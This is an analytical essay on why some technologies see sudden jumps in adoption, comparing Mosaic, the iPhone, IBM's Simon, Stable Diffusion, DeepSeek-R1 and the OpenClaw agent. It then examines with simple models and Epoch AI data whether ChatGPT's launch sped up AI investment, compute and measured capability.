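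Tim Berners-Lee had a working web browser at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, by the end of 1990, and put the software on the internet in August 1991. W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web*, a timeline from the web's standards body, lists three graphical browsers that others had written for Unix workstations by January 1993: Erwise, Viola and Midas. A colleague demonstrated Viola to programmers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Two programmers there, Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina, then wrote Mosaic, which the centre released in early 1993.

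Most of Mosaic's original features resembled Viola's, but Mosaic showed pictures on the same page as the text, while earlier browsers opened them in a separate window. It was also reliable and easy for beginners to install, and from September 1993 it ran on Windows and Macintosh computers, which far more people owned.

*Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) compares the web's share of NSFNET traffic with the shares of older services, including FTP, a system for copying files, and Gopher, a system of text menus from the University of Minnesota.

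| Month | FTP | Gopher | Web | Number of websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 42.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 130 |
| December 1993 | 40.9% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 623 |
| June 1994 | 35.2% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 2,738 |
| December 1994 | 31.7% | 3.6% | 16.0% | 10,022 |
| March 1995 | 24.2% | 2.5% | 23.9% | Not given |

The web's share of network traffic rose 32-fold in 18 months, while total traffic only doubled each year. In *WWW packet count info and history*, Sanders (1994) used figures up to September 1994 and found that web traffic was doubling about every four months while Gopher traffic grew roughly linearly. The jump in adoption was not instant, as the web still carried only 2.2% of the traffic at the end of Mosaic's first year.

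Traffic is an imperfect measure of how many people used the web. Berners-Lee (1993), in *Latest NSFnet trends*, warned that the count missed whatever Mosaic fetched from Gopher and FTP servers, so it understated the use of browsers. But pictures take up much more data than text, so part of the rise may have come from pages with more images. *Origin of "Hobbes" figures for Web server growth during the 1990s*, a post on a historians' mailing list, notes that Gray's website counts came from no official research project and were not peer reviewed, though they may still be the best available.

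It's also hard to say how much of the web's growth Mosaic caused. W3C's timeline lists 26 reasonably reliable web servers in November 1992 and around 50 known ones in January 1993, so the web was already growing fast. Mosaic also appeared just as its main rival, Gopher, became less attractive. In February 1993 the University of Minnesota announced licence fees for Gopher, which drove many of Gopher's volunteers to the web, and in April CERN declared that anyone could use the web's technology without paying.

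In December 1993, the New York Times devoted a page and a half of its business section to the web and Mosaic, and the Guardian and the Economist also covered the web. Press attention to Mosaic came about ten months after its first release, but well before the web had a large share of internet traffic.

### The iPhone

The iPhone's most admired feature was multi-touch, which lets a screen respond to several fingers at once. Nimish Mehta developed a multi-touch tablet at the University of Toronto in 1982, and Bob Boie developed a multi-touch screen at Bell Labs in 1984, according to Public Radio Tulsa (2011). Apple's version came about 25 years after Mehta's tablet.

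Smartphones also existed before the iPhone launched in 2007. Increment, a software magazine, describes the PalmPilot, a $299 pocket organiser that sold well to business users, and the BlackBerry 5810 of 2002, which combined a phone with email and a calendar. Apple replaced the physical keyboard with a large screen and made web browsing much better. But the first iPhone could not run other companies' apps until Apple opened its App Store in July 2008.

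The iPhone drew attention before it went on sale. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, presented it on 9 January 2007, almost six months before its release. Three days after the presentation, Buxton (2007) first published *Multi-Touch Systems that I Have Known and Loved*, his history of the field. Buxton, who had worked on multi-touch himself, later explained that an especially large number of people had asked him about it since Apple's and Microsoft's announcements that year.

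Apple (2007) announced that it sold its millionth iPhone on 9 September, 74 days after the launch on 29 June, though those dates are only 72 days apart. The iPod had taken almost two years to reach a million. IPWatchdog's *A brief history of smartphones* (2017) gives iPhone sales of 270,000 for the third quarter of 2007. Apple's third quarter ended on 30 June, so people must have bought these phones in the first two days, at a rate of 135,000 a day. The other 730,000 sold over the next ten weeks, at about 10,000 a day.

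Apple also cut the price of the 8-gigabyte model from $599 to $399 four days before the millionth sale. When it announced the cut, Apple said it was already on track to sell a million by the end of the month, so the cut may have brought the milestone forward by at most a few weeks.

| Apple's financial year (to September) | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones sold (millions) | 1.4 | 11.6 | 20.7 | 40.0 | 72.3 | 125.0 |

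After the first full year, sales grew 73% to 93% a year, and the iPhone did not suddenly become popular in any single year. About nine in ten of the iPhones in the table were sold in 2010 or later, when the iPhone was no longer new.

Apple (2008) announced that the second model, the iPhone 3G, sold a million units in its first three days in July 2008. That was about 25 times faster than the first model, though the phone itself had not improved by nearly that much. Apple launched it in 21 countries, at a lower price and on faster networks. The App Store had opened the day before the launch, and many buyers had had a year to see other people's iPhones.

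Most Americans took much longer to get a smartphone, and many never chose an iPhone. By April 2015, almost two-thirds of Americans had a smartphone. Worldwide sales in 2016 came to just over 216 million iPhones and more than 1.27 billion phones running Android, Google's rival system.

### Simon

Simon was a touchscreen mobile phone that also worked as a pocket organiser, fax machine and pager. BellSouth, a telephone company, began selling it in August 1994 for $899. It sold about 50,000 before dropping the phone six months later.

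Harry McCracken reviewed Simon that October and recalls its faults in Fast Company's *How IBM invented the smartphone, then abandoned it*. Users had to turn the phone sideways to type and sometimes waited ten seconds for it to respond. The Computer History Museum's *IBM/BellSouth Simon Personal Communicator* gives the phone's talk time as under half an hour.

Simon was also limited by the services and networks available at the time. IBM's 1992 prototype had displayed news, maps, weather and share prices, but only as static pictures. Its designer, Frank Canova, had scanned the share prices from a newspaper. *Simon History*, a collection from the engineers who built the phone, explains that IBM left these apps out of the finished product because no commercial internet services existed to supply the data. Simon fetched email by dialling a remote computer over an analogue mobile network.

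HuffPost's *Before Smartphones, There Was Simon* endorses Bloomberg Businessweek's argument that a new device needs "a rich ecosystem" around it. This fits IBM's Simon well, since the PalmPilot, BlackBerry and iPhone all came after the consumer internet. But IBM also gave up early. It began work on a smaller successor, code-named Neon, which rotated its text when the user tilted it. IBM then moved the work to another city without the original team and eventually abandoned it.

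Whether Simon counts as a failure depends on what it is compared with. Its engineers point out that Apple sold only about 200 of its first computer, the Apple I, and McCracken doesn't think selling 50,000 units was an abject failure for such an ambitious product. But unlike Simon, the Apple I had a successful successor.

### What diffusion theory explains

Researchers who study how innovations spread often find an S-curve: few people adopt at first, then many do at once, and growth slows as the remaining non-adopters run out. The simplest version is the logistic curve,

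log(F / (1 − F)) = a + kt,

where F is the share that has adopted, t is time, k is the speed of growth and a sets the starting point. The web's share of traffic allows a small test, if we treat all the traffic on NSFNET as the most the web could have reached. A curve drawn through the shares for December 1993 and June 1994 has k = 0.18 a month. It predicts 15.8% for December 1994 and 24.2% for March 1995. The actual shares were 16.0% and 23.9%.

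That is very close, but the result depends heavily on the starting dates. A forecaster using June and December 1993 would have predicted 31% for December 1994, nearly twice the true figure. The S-curve describes the web's growth well once that growth had settled down, but it would have been a poor guide in the months just after Mosaic's release.

Thresholds offer an explanation of the first takeoff. Each person adopts a product when it's worth more to them than the price and trouble of using it, and people differ in how much they value it. If those values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, then

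share willing to buy = Φ((μ − c) / s),

where c is the cost and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take a phone that is worth $300 to the average person, with a standard deviation of $150 (both invented). At Simon's price of $899, about 0.003% of people would buy it. At $599 it's 2.3%, and at $399 it's 25%. A $300 cut adds about two percentage points, and a further $200 adds 23. Improving the product has the same effect as cutting the price, because it raises μ. Steady progress can therefore produce almost no adoption for years and then a great deal in a short time, with no jump in the technology.

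Mosaic made the web much easier to use for people who already had an internet connection. IBM's Simon, an early smartphone, was expensive and did too little. The iPhone cost less than Simon, and people valued it far more than earlier smartphones.

But thresholds would have explained the opposite outcomes just as easily. If Simon had sold ten million units, we would say that it had crossed the threshold of usability by letting people carry email with them. The theory can be tested only if someone identifies the threshold beforehand, and a list of faults doesn't do that. In 1994 McCracken criticized Simon for lacking cut and paste, which he thought any computer needed. The iPhone also lacked it for two years, and millions of people bought one anyway.

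His review is still some evidence for the theory, because he wrote it before the outcome was known. He thought "adventurous mobile workers" might find Simon worthwhile, which suggests a small market. But one cautious review does not provide a method for predicting which product will take off.

### Survivorship bias

Buxton calls the long, obscure period before a breakthrough the "Long Nose of Innovation", and uses the iPhone's multi-touch as an example. He seems right that successful products follow such a period, and Mosaic supports this. One clear case is enough to refute the idea that a jump in adoption always requires a jump in capability. But we can't learn from successes alone how often a mature technology needs only a good product to reach mass use.

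Drawing conclusions from successes alone is a mistake called survivorship bias. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new products, 20 succeed, and 19 of those use mature technology. If 931 of the 980 failures also use it, the success rate for products with mature technology is 19 out of 950, or 2%. The rate for the other 50 products is also 2%, so maturity makes no difference. If only 294 of the failures use it, the success rate is 19 out of 313, or 6%, compared with about 0.15% for the rest. Someone who studied only the 20 successes could not tell the two cases apart.

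Many products failed in the markets where Mosaic and the iPhone succeeded. The browsers Erwise, Viola and Midas had graphical interfaces before Mosaic, but none had a comparable effect. *The Smartphone*, Elizabeth Woyke's history of the industry, covers early models from IBM, Nokia, Ericsson, Palm and BlackBerry's maker. Most did not sell well, and some were famous flops.

A fairer sample would include everything launched in a field over some period, whether or not it succeeded. The four free public chatbots launched from August to November 2022 are a rough sample of this kind, and only ChatGPT was a big success. Even a sample this small is more informative than adding another famous product to the list.

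Simon is an unusual failure because people remember it, mainly for being the first smartphone in a market that later became enormous. Products that failed in markets that never grew have left fewer traces, so even a list that includes well-known flops probably makes success look more common than it was.

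## Stable Diffusion, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenClaw: other sudden successes in AI

Stable Diffusion is an image generator, DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese language model, and OpenClaw is an assistant that carries out tasks on its user's computer. Each became famous within days or weeks. They have the same survivorship bias as Mosaic and the iPhone, but they can still show what changed just before a surge in popularity, because the release dates of the models and their nearest rivals are known.

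### Stable Diffusion

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, a computer mixes a picture, x₀, with random noise, ε:

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

Here t is the step number, and aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, when hardly anything of the picture remains. A neural network estimates the noise from the noisy picture and the step number, and training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and ε. To make a new picture, the computer starts with pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise at each of many steps. If the network is also trained on captions, a user's description can guide the result.

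Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made high-quality pictures this way in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). The method was slow because the network had to process every pixel at every step. In December 2021, Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and others published latent diffusion, which removes the noise from a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion compresses it to 16,384, so the network has 48 times fewer numbers to process. Esser and Rombach led the Stable Diffusion project, which built on the earlier work on latent diffusion, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

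OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, also a diffusion model, in April 2022, but people had to join a waiting list to use it. It also had filters that blocked pictures of public figures and content that OpenAI considered too toxic. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) describes Stable Diffusion as similar in function but without those filters. Stability AI gave the code to just over a thousand researchers in early August. PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) reported that the company released the model to everyone on 22 August.

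Anyone could then download the code and the model's parameters. Willison (2022) noted in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the licence also allowed commercial use, and he thought the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". According to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022), the model was expected to run on a single graphics card with 5.1 gigabytes of memory, though a MacBook would need minutes for each picture. Many people already owned a suitable card. Before ChatGPT, chipmakers were producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games (Second Thoughts, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, 2026).

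Stable Diffusion was arguably a large jump in the quality of pictures a home computer could make, which is presumably what most users cared about. It was not a jump over the best existing systems, because DALL-E 2 had been making comparable pictures for four months.

Nobody has a good count of Stable Diffusion's users, because people could copy the files and run them without telling Stability AI. Stability AI announced $101 million in funding that October, the same month Altman named it in his email about releasing something soon. OpenAI dropped DALL-E 2's waiting list on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release. Competition is an obvious explanation, though OpenAI had been admitting people in growing numbers since July.

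### DeepSeek-R1

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it gives its answer. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums and programming exercises, so the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Willison (2025) dates the start of this approach to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an ordinary language model called V3 in December 2024, followed on 20 January 2025 by R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

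R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the best model available. In DeepSeek's own paper, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1 and 39.2% for V3. R1 was therefore a large improvement on V3, but OpenAI had already made a similar improvement with o1.

Access changed much more. OpenAI reserved o1 for paying users, while DeepSeek put R1 in a free app and let anyone download its parameters. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *2025 Year in Review* that the app also gave most people their first look at a model's reasoning. A Google model had shown its reasoning earlier, but he says almost no one knew. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of the App Store.

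On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The company lost $593 billion in market value, according to Willison's review of the year, cited by snowan in *2025*. Investors feared that if good models were so cheap to train, AI companies would need fewer chips. But the training cost that worried them, about $5.6 million, was for V3, and DeepSeek had published it a month earlier. It seems likely that most investors had never heard of DeepSeek until its app became popular, though some may have needed the intervening weeks to judge whether the model was any good.

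DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure covers only the final training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or chip purchases. Comparing it with the billions that American companies were spending in total made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient than it was.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that V3's cost was on trend. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. His argument amounts to the formula

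expected cost = C / (4ᵗ × g),

where C is what an earlier model cost, t is the number of years since its training, and g allows for the new model being weaker. For comparison he used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before V3 for "a few" tens of millions of dollars. He thought it generous to V3 to set g at only 2. With t at a full year, V3 should have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet.

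DeepSeek's $5.6 million would then be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost about $45 million, or $32 million with t at nine months. "A few tens of millions" covers both figures, so V3's cost is compatible with the trend, but the numbers are too vague to support a stronger conclusion. They also come mostly from Amodei, who ran a competitor and wrote the essay to defend American limits on selling chips to China. He did think it was new that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings.

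Mowshowitz also considers the panic overblown. He thought DeepSeek was an impressive laboratory but about eight months behind the American leaders. On METR's trend, AI time horizons grow by a factor of between two and three in eight months. People had compared R1's best features with its rivals' and assumed that DeepSeek would keep catching up at the same rate. Reasoning models had only just appeared, and a small amount of computing then brought large gains, so it was unusually easy to follow the leaders. DeepSeek's next releases, including an improved R1 in May, caused no comparable stir. Nvidia's share price had recovered by June.

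OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, eleven days after R1's release. OpenAI had previewed the model in December, so R1 can't have prompted the company to develop it, though it may have affected the decision to offer it free.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions. Users message it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can sort email, manage a calendar, browse the web or run programs. It runs on the user's own computer. Fortune (2026) describes it as "always on", meaning it doesn't need a prompt for every action.

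Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began OpenClaw as a weekend project. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, dates the first saved code to 24 November 2025, though an earlier note of his (2026) gives the 25th, perhaps because of time zones. An earlier name, Clawdbot, was a pun on Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers objected. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on the 29th.

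The surge had started by then. *Agents Unleashed*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, traces it to a post on the technology forum Hacker News in late January. Fortune credits some of the project's popularity to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents posted manifestos and discussed consciousness. People could share these posts, as they had shared screenshots of ChatGPT.

People usually measure OpenClaw's growth by its stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Account holders star a project by clicking a button. The last column shows the average number of stars gained per day since the previous row.

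| Date in 2026 | Stars | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Over 100,000 | |
| 15 February | 196,000 | 5,600 |
| 3 March | 250,829 | 3,400 |
| 24 March | 335,000 | 4,000 |
| Late April | 360,000 | 800 |
| 26 August | 388,000 | 200 |

The January total comes from the post in which OpenClaw (2026) announced its new name, and the August one from GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Li and colleagues describe February as "sustained acceleration", with 6,600 new stars a day. Their average is correct only if the project had 60,000 stars on 2 February. It had far more, so growth was already slowing, until a surge of interest in China sped it up again in March. Traffic from Chinese addresses rose about fifteenfold in a month.

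They also calculate that OpenClaw gained its first 100,000 stars 419 times as fast as Linux, a figure that assumes Linux took 30 years to collect its 218,000. But Linux has been on GitHub only since 2011. Over those 14 years it averaged about 41 stars a day, which lowers the ratio to about 200.

Estimates of how many people used OpenClaw vary widely. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) found more than 21,000 copies visible on the public internet on 31 January. This is a minimum, because the program is meant to run out of public view. *Governance by Design* (2026) estimates over two million monthly users in March from GitHub visits and downloads, but downloads may overstate the number of users, because automated systems also download software and one person may download it many times. Even two million users after four months would be much slower growth than ChatGPT's, which reached one million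 in five days.

The excitement faded within months. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied the public catalogue of OpenClaw skills, which are written instructions that teach the agent a task. The catalogue grew from 33,399 entries in March to 65,175 in June, but people added new ones fastest in March, and over three-quarters of the entries had neither a star nor a comment. Changes to OpenClaw's own code peaked at 16,832 in May and fell to 7,124 in June, still three times the December figure. These counts overstate the number of people involved, because some automated systems submitted hundreds of changes each, according to a maintainer quoted by GitHub.

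### What OpenClaw added

OpenClaw has no language model of its own, so users connect it to one they choose. *OpenClaw*, a page on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, lists 498 models that people have used with the software through the marketplace. Nine of the ten most used in one month came from Chinese companies, and several were small, cheap versions. The figures exclude people who pay Anthropic or OpenAI directly, but evidently many users didn't need the strongest model.

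United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* argues that action, not "smarter models", defined OpenClaw. People had to write code to use earlier agent software, but with OpenClaw they only had to send a WhatsApp message. All Things Open's *OpenClaw* agrees that everything around the model mattered more than the model itself.

OpenClaw appealed to users partly because it had access to their files, accounts and command line, which a large company would have hesitated to give an agent. The maintainers told GitHub that users complained when they tightened restrictions. This access also carried risks, and Li and colleagues cite reports of 1,184 malicious skills in the catalogue. Stable Diffusion's lack of filters had a similar appeal, and in both cases a small developer accepted risks that OpenAI or Google would not.

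AutoGPT, a free agent released in March 2023, shows the limits of this explanation. O'Reilly compares the excitement over OpenClaw with the reaction to AutoGPT, and asks why OpenClaw took off when so many others hadn't. AutoGPT could also pursue a goal by itself, and it went viral, but it often got stuck and few people kept using it. It required some technical skill and had no WhatsApp interface, but it also ran on GPT-4, and much better models were available by the end of 2025.

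In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) picks the three points at which he thinks AI changed most between November 2025 and November 2026. All three mark gains in the models' ability. He leaves out OpenClaw, although he had said in May that it was "taking the world by storm" by February.

His first inflection point shows fairly clearly how a new model can change an existing product. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent for programmers, in February 2025, but Willison didn't use it every day because he had to correct it too often. Nine months later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, with which Claude Code usually got things right. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) calls Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line", after which something that hadn't really worked began to work.

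A small gain can do this because one mistake can spoil the whole task, as one wrong digit spoiled GPT-3's sums. If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 10. If the agent fails, the programmer loses another 20 minutes finding out why and then does the job by hand, so the expected time is

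10 + 80 × (1 − pⁿ) minutes.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 20 steps | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 61 minutes |
| 97% | 54% | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 25 minutes |

(The times and probabilities are invented.) When the agent gets 95% of steps right, using it wastes a little time, and at 97% it saves a quarter of an hour. A programmer would say the agent had suddenly started working, though its score on a benchmark of single steps would have risen by only two points.

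By coincidence, Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, the day Steinberger saved his first piece of code for OpenClaw. Models became reliable enough for everyday programming that month, many programmers discovered this over the December holidays, and OpenClaw went viral in late January. Models with this ability had been on sale for two months before most people saw what an agent could do. Willison's account is one expert's experience, mostly of writing code, and it's less certain that sorting email needed the same improvement. Still, OpenClaw had no model of its own and probably depended on other models getting better.

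### The launches compared

| Launch | Technical step | Change in access or price | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic, 1993 | Small: pictures beside the text, easier to install | Free, and soon on ordinary computers | Adoption jump over about two years |
| Simon, 1994 | New combination of phone and organiser | $899 | No jump |
| iPhone, 2007 | Moderate: multi-touch and much better web browsing | $599, then $399 | Attention jump before launch, adoption over years |
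| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Small in quality, large in computing needed | Waiting list replaced by a free download | Attention jump, and adoption of unknown size |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Small on benchmarks, larger in conversation | Paid tool replaced by a free web page | Adoption and attention jumps, then investment |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Large | $20 a month | Little change in traffic |
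| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Small beside o1 | Free app and free download | Attention jump and a fall in share prices |
| OpenClaw, January 2026 | Small: existing models, connected to chat apps | Free, with no programming needed | Attention jump, and adoption mostly among enthusiasts |

Apart from the iPhone, which was expensive, the launches in the table that led to a jump all made something free or much easier to get, and most of their technology was already in use. Second Thoughts argues that the web spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Stable Diffusion similarly relied on gaming cards, and OpenClaw on chat apps. GPT-4 was the largest technical step in the table but produced one of the weakest responses. Easy access was not enough by itself, though, as BlenderBot 3 had shown.

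Some of the surges also lasted longer than others. ChatGPT and the iPhone kept gaining users for years, while OpenClaw's growth in GitHub stars fell by more than 90% between February and the summer. Star counts don't show whether its early users stayed.

Unlike the other releases, DeepSeek-R1 had its largest effect on share prices. Nvidia lost about six times as much market value in a day as Google's parent had lost over Bard's mistake in 2023, in response to a model that roughly equalled one already on sale. Neither fall was itself a change in spending on AI, and some immediate spending rose after R1's release. Mowshowitz recalls people rushing to buy Nvidia chips to run the model.

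## Whether ChatGPT changed the pace of AI development

ChatGPT's popularity could speed up technical progress only indirectly, mainly by leading companies to spend more on chips, data centres and research. Nvidia's May 2023 forecast was an early sign of this spending. But spending, computing power and measured ability did not all speed up at the same time, and some of the increase would have come without ChatGPT.

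### Spending

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The table gives the largest data-centre companies' capex, from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), covers all corporate investment in AI companies worldwide, including funding rounds, mergers and share offerings.

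| Year | Capex of the largest companies ($ billion) | Corporate investment in AI ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | 222 |
| 2021 | 131 | 361 |
| 2022 | 159 | 253 |
| 2023 | 154 | 201 |
| 2024 | 241 | 253 |
| 2025 | 416 | 582 |
| 2026 | 777 (partly forecast) | |

Vanguard's total for 2025 presumably covers Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, because it matches the total for those four in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2026 figure is plausible, since Goldman (2026) reported in April, in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, that the four could spend more than $700 billion.

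Capital expenditure and AI investment both fell in the year after ChatGPT's launch. Capital expenditure rose steeply from 2024, while AI investment only returned to its 2022 level that year and then more than doubled in 2025.

It's less clear when capex overtook its earlier trend. Capex grew 28% a year from 2020 to 2022. At that rate, the companies would have spent about $798 billion from 2023 to 2025, close to the $811 billion they actually spent. By this comparison, spending was far above trend only in 2026, when it would have been $427 billion at the same growth rate. But two years is a short baseline, and these two included a pandemic boom in online shopping, for which Amazon built warehouses. If capex had kept growing at its 2022 rate of 21%, it would have reached about $285 billion in 2025, well below the actual figure.

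The companies also reacted at different speeds. Microsoft raised its capital spending by 45% in 2023, while Meta and Amazon's cloud division cut theirs. Google declared its "code red" within weeks of the launch, but Platformonomics finds that Google took more than a year to start building noticeably faster.

Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), and $170.9 billion in 2025. These figures imply a fivefold rise, but the 2026 edition reports growth of more than 200%, so Stanford may have revised the 2024 figure upwards. Total private investment in AI fell from $113 billion in 2022 to $104 billion in 2023. If ChatGPT drew investors to generative AI in its first year, they must have put less money into other kinds of AI.

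### Chips and training runs

Chip sales responded much sooner. The table totals Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's AI chips. The last column converts older and weaker chips into the equivalent number of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023.

| Quarter | Nvidia AI chips sold | Computing power (in H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 |
| July–September 2022 | 221,000 | 74,000 |
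| October–December 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 |
| January–March 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 |
| April–June 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 |
| July–September 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 |
| October–December 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 |

Nvidia's chip sales were falling when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and a year later they were nearly three times as high. The computing power sold per quarter rose almost sixfold, because Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful. Nvidia had started to ship the H100 before the launch, so some of this growth would have happened without ChatGPT. After 2023, growth slowed to about 2.5-fold a year across all chipmakers, according to Epoch AI.

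At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the chips in the table were worth $2.5 billion in the last quarter of 2022 and $11.4 billion a year later. The increase was less than 25% of what the large companies spent in a typical quarter of 2023, so they could afford their share of it without raising total capex, presumably by cutting other projects.

Growth in the computing power used to train the largest models shows no clear change around ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that it grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. For the period from February 2022, the best estimate is 4.4-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8, so a large change in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

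Another test is to start from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and extend the trend:

C(t) = 3 × 10²³ × gᵗ,

where C is the computing power used for the largest model, t is the number of years since May 2020 and g is the growth factor. Epoch AI made this calculation for GPT-4 and for Google's Gemini Ultra. The last row extends it to Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run.

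| Model | Release | Forecast with g = 4 | Forecast with g = 5 | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

GPT-4 finished training before ChatGPT's launch, so it can't show any effect of the launch. Grok 4 was trained afterward, and it still falls between the two forecasts. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of fivefold a year since 2020.

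ChatGPT may still have had a large effect on training, because staying on an exponential trend gets more expensive every year. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much chip performance every year (an assumed figure), fivefold annual growth in training compute requires spending 5 / (1.4 × 1.4), or about 2.6 times as much on chips each year. After three years, spending is about 17 times as high. Without the money that followed ChatGPT, the trend might well have flattened.

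### A faster rise in measured ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI built a related index for mathematics with the formula

P(correct answer) = σ(a × (θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The fitting procedure estimates all three from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A model can therefore get a high score by solving hard questions, even if it has taken different tests from its rivals.

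Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the capabilities index between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards, which is 85% faster. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. A single straight line did better in between a tenth and a fifth of the resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

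The best models improved very slowly in the year before the break. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the top score 13 months later was GPT-4 Turbo's 127.3. GPT-4's score is uncertain by about nine points, so the gain could have been larger. Still, it's hard to find any sign that ChatGPT had sped up progress in the best models by the spring of 2024.

### Money, reasoning models or benchmarks

Extra investment takes time to produce a better model. Nvidia's sales first jumped between April and June 2023. Training runs lasted about three months in 2024, judging by Epoch AI's projection that they would reach nine months around 2027. Even with no time spent installing the chips, a laboratory that received them in mid-2023, trained a model on them for three months and tested it for seven, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would not have released the model until the spring of 2024.

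New data centres took longer. The first with the computing power of 100,000 H100s was Colossus 1, which Epoch AI dates to September 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's launch. On the same assumptions, a model trained there would have come out in mid-2025. OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Most of the money therefore arrived too late to explain a break in April 2024, though it could have helped to sustain the faster pace.

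The timing of the estimated break is consistent with reasoning models as the cause, even though OpenAI released the first ones five months later, in September 2024. Epoch AI's method forces the two lines to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump and starts the steeper line early instead. The first reasoning models scored about 3 or 4 points above the previous record. Epoch AI estimates that since September 2024 the record has risen by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning have gained 6. If reasoning models started 3 or 4 points ahead and improved 8 points a year faster, their line, extended backward, would cross the older one four and a half to six months before their release, in March or April 2024.

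Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted results they had not been fitted to. On three of four measures, the best was a pair of separate lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. Models without reasoning improved much more slowly even though they also benefited from the investment boom, which is evidence against money as the main cause of the acceleration. This evidence isn't decisive, because laboratories probably moved their best people and most of their new chips to reasoning. DeepSeek's rapid success with R1 is further evidence against money as the main cause, since the company had far less computing power than its American rivals.

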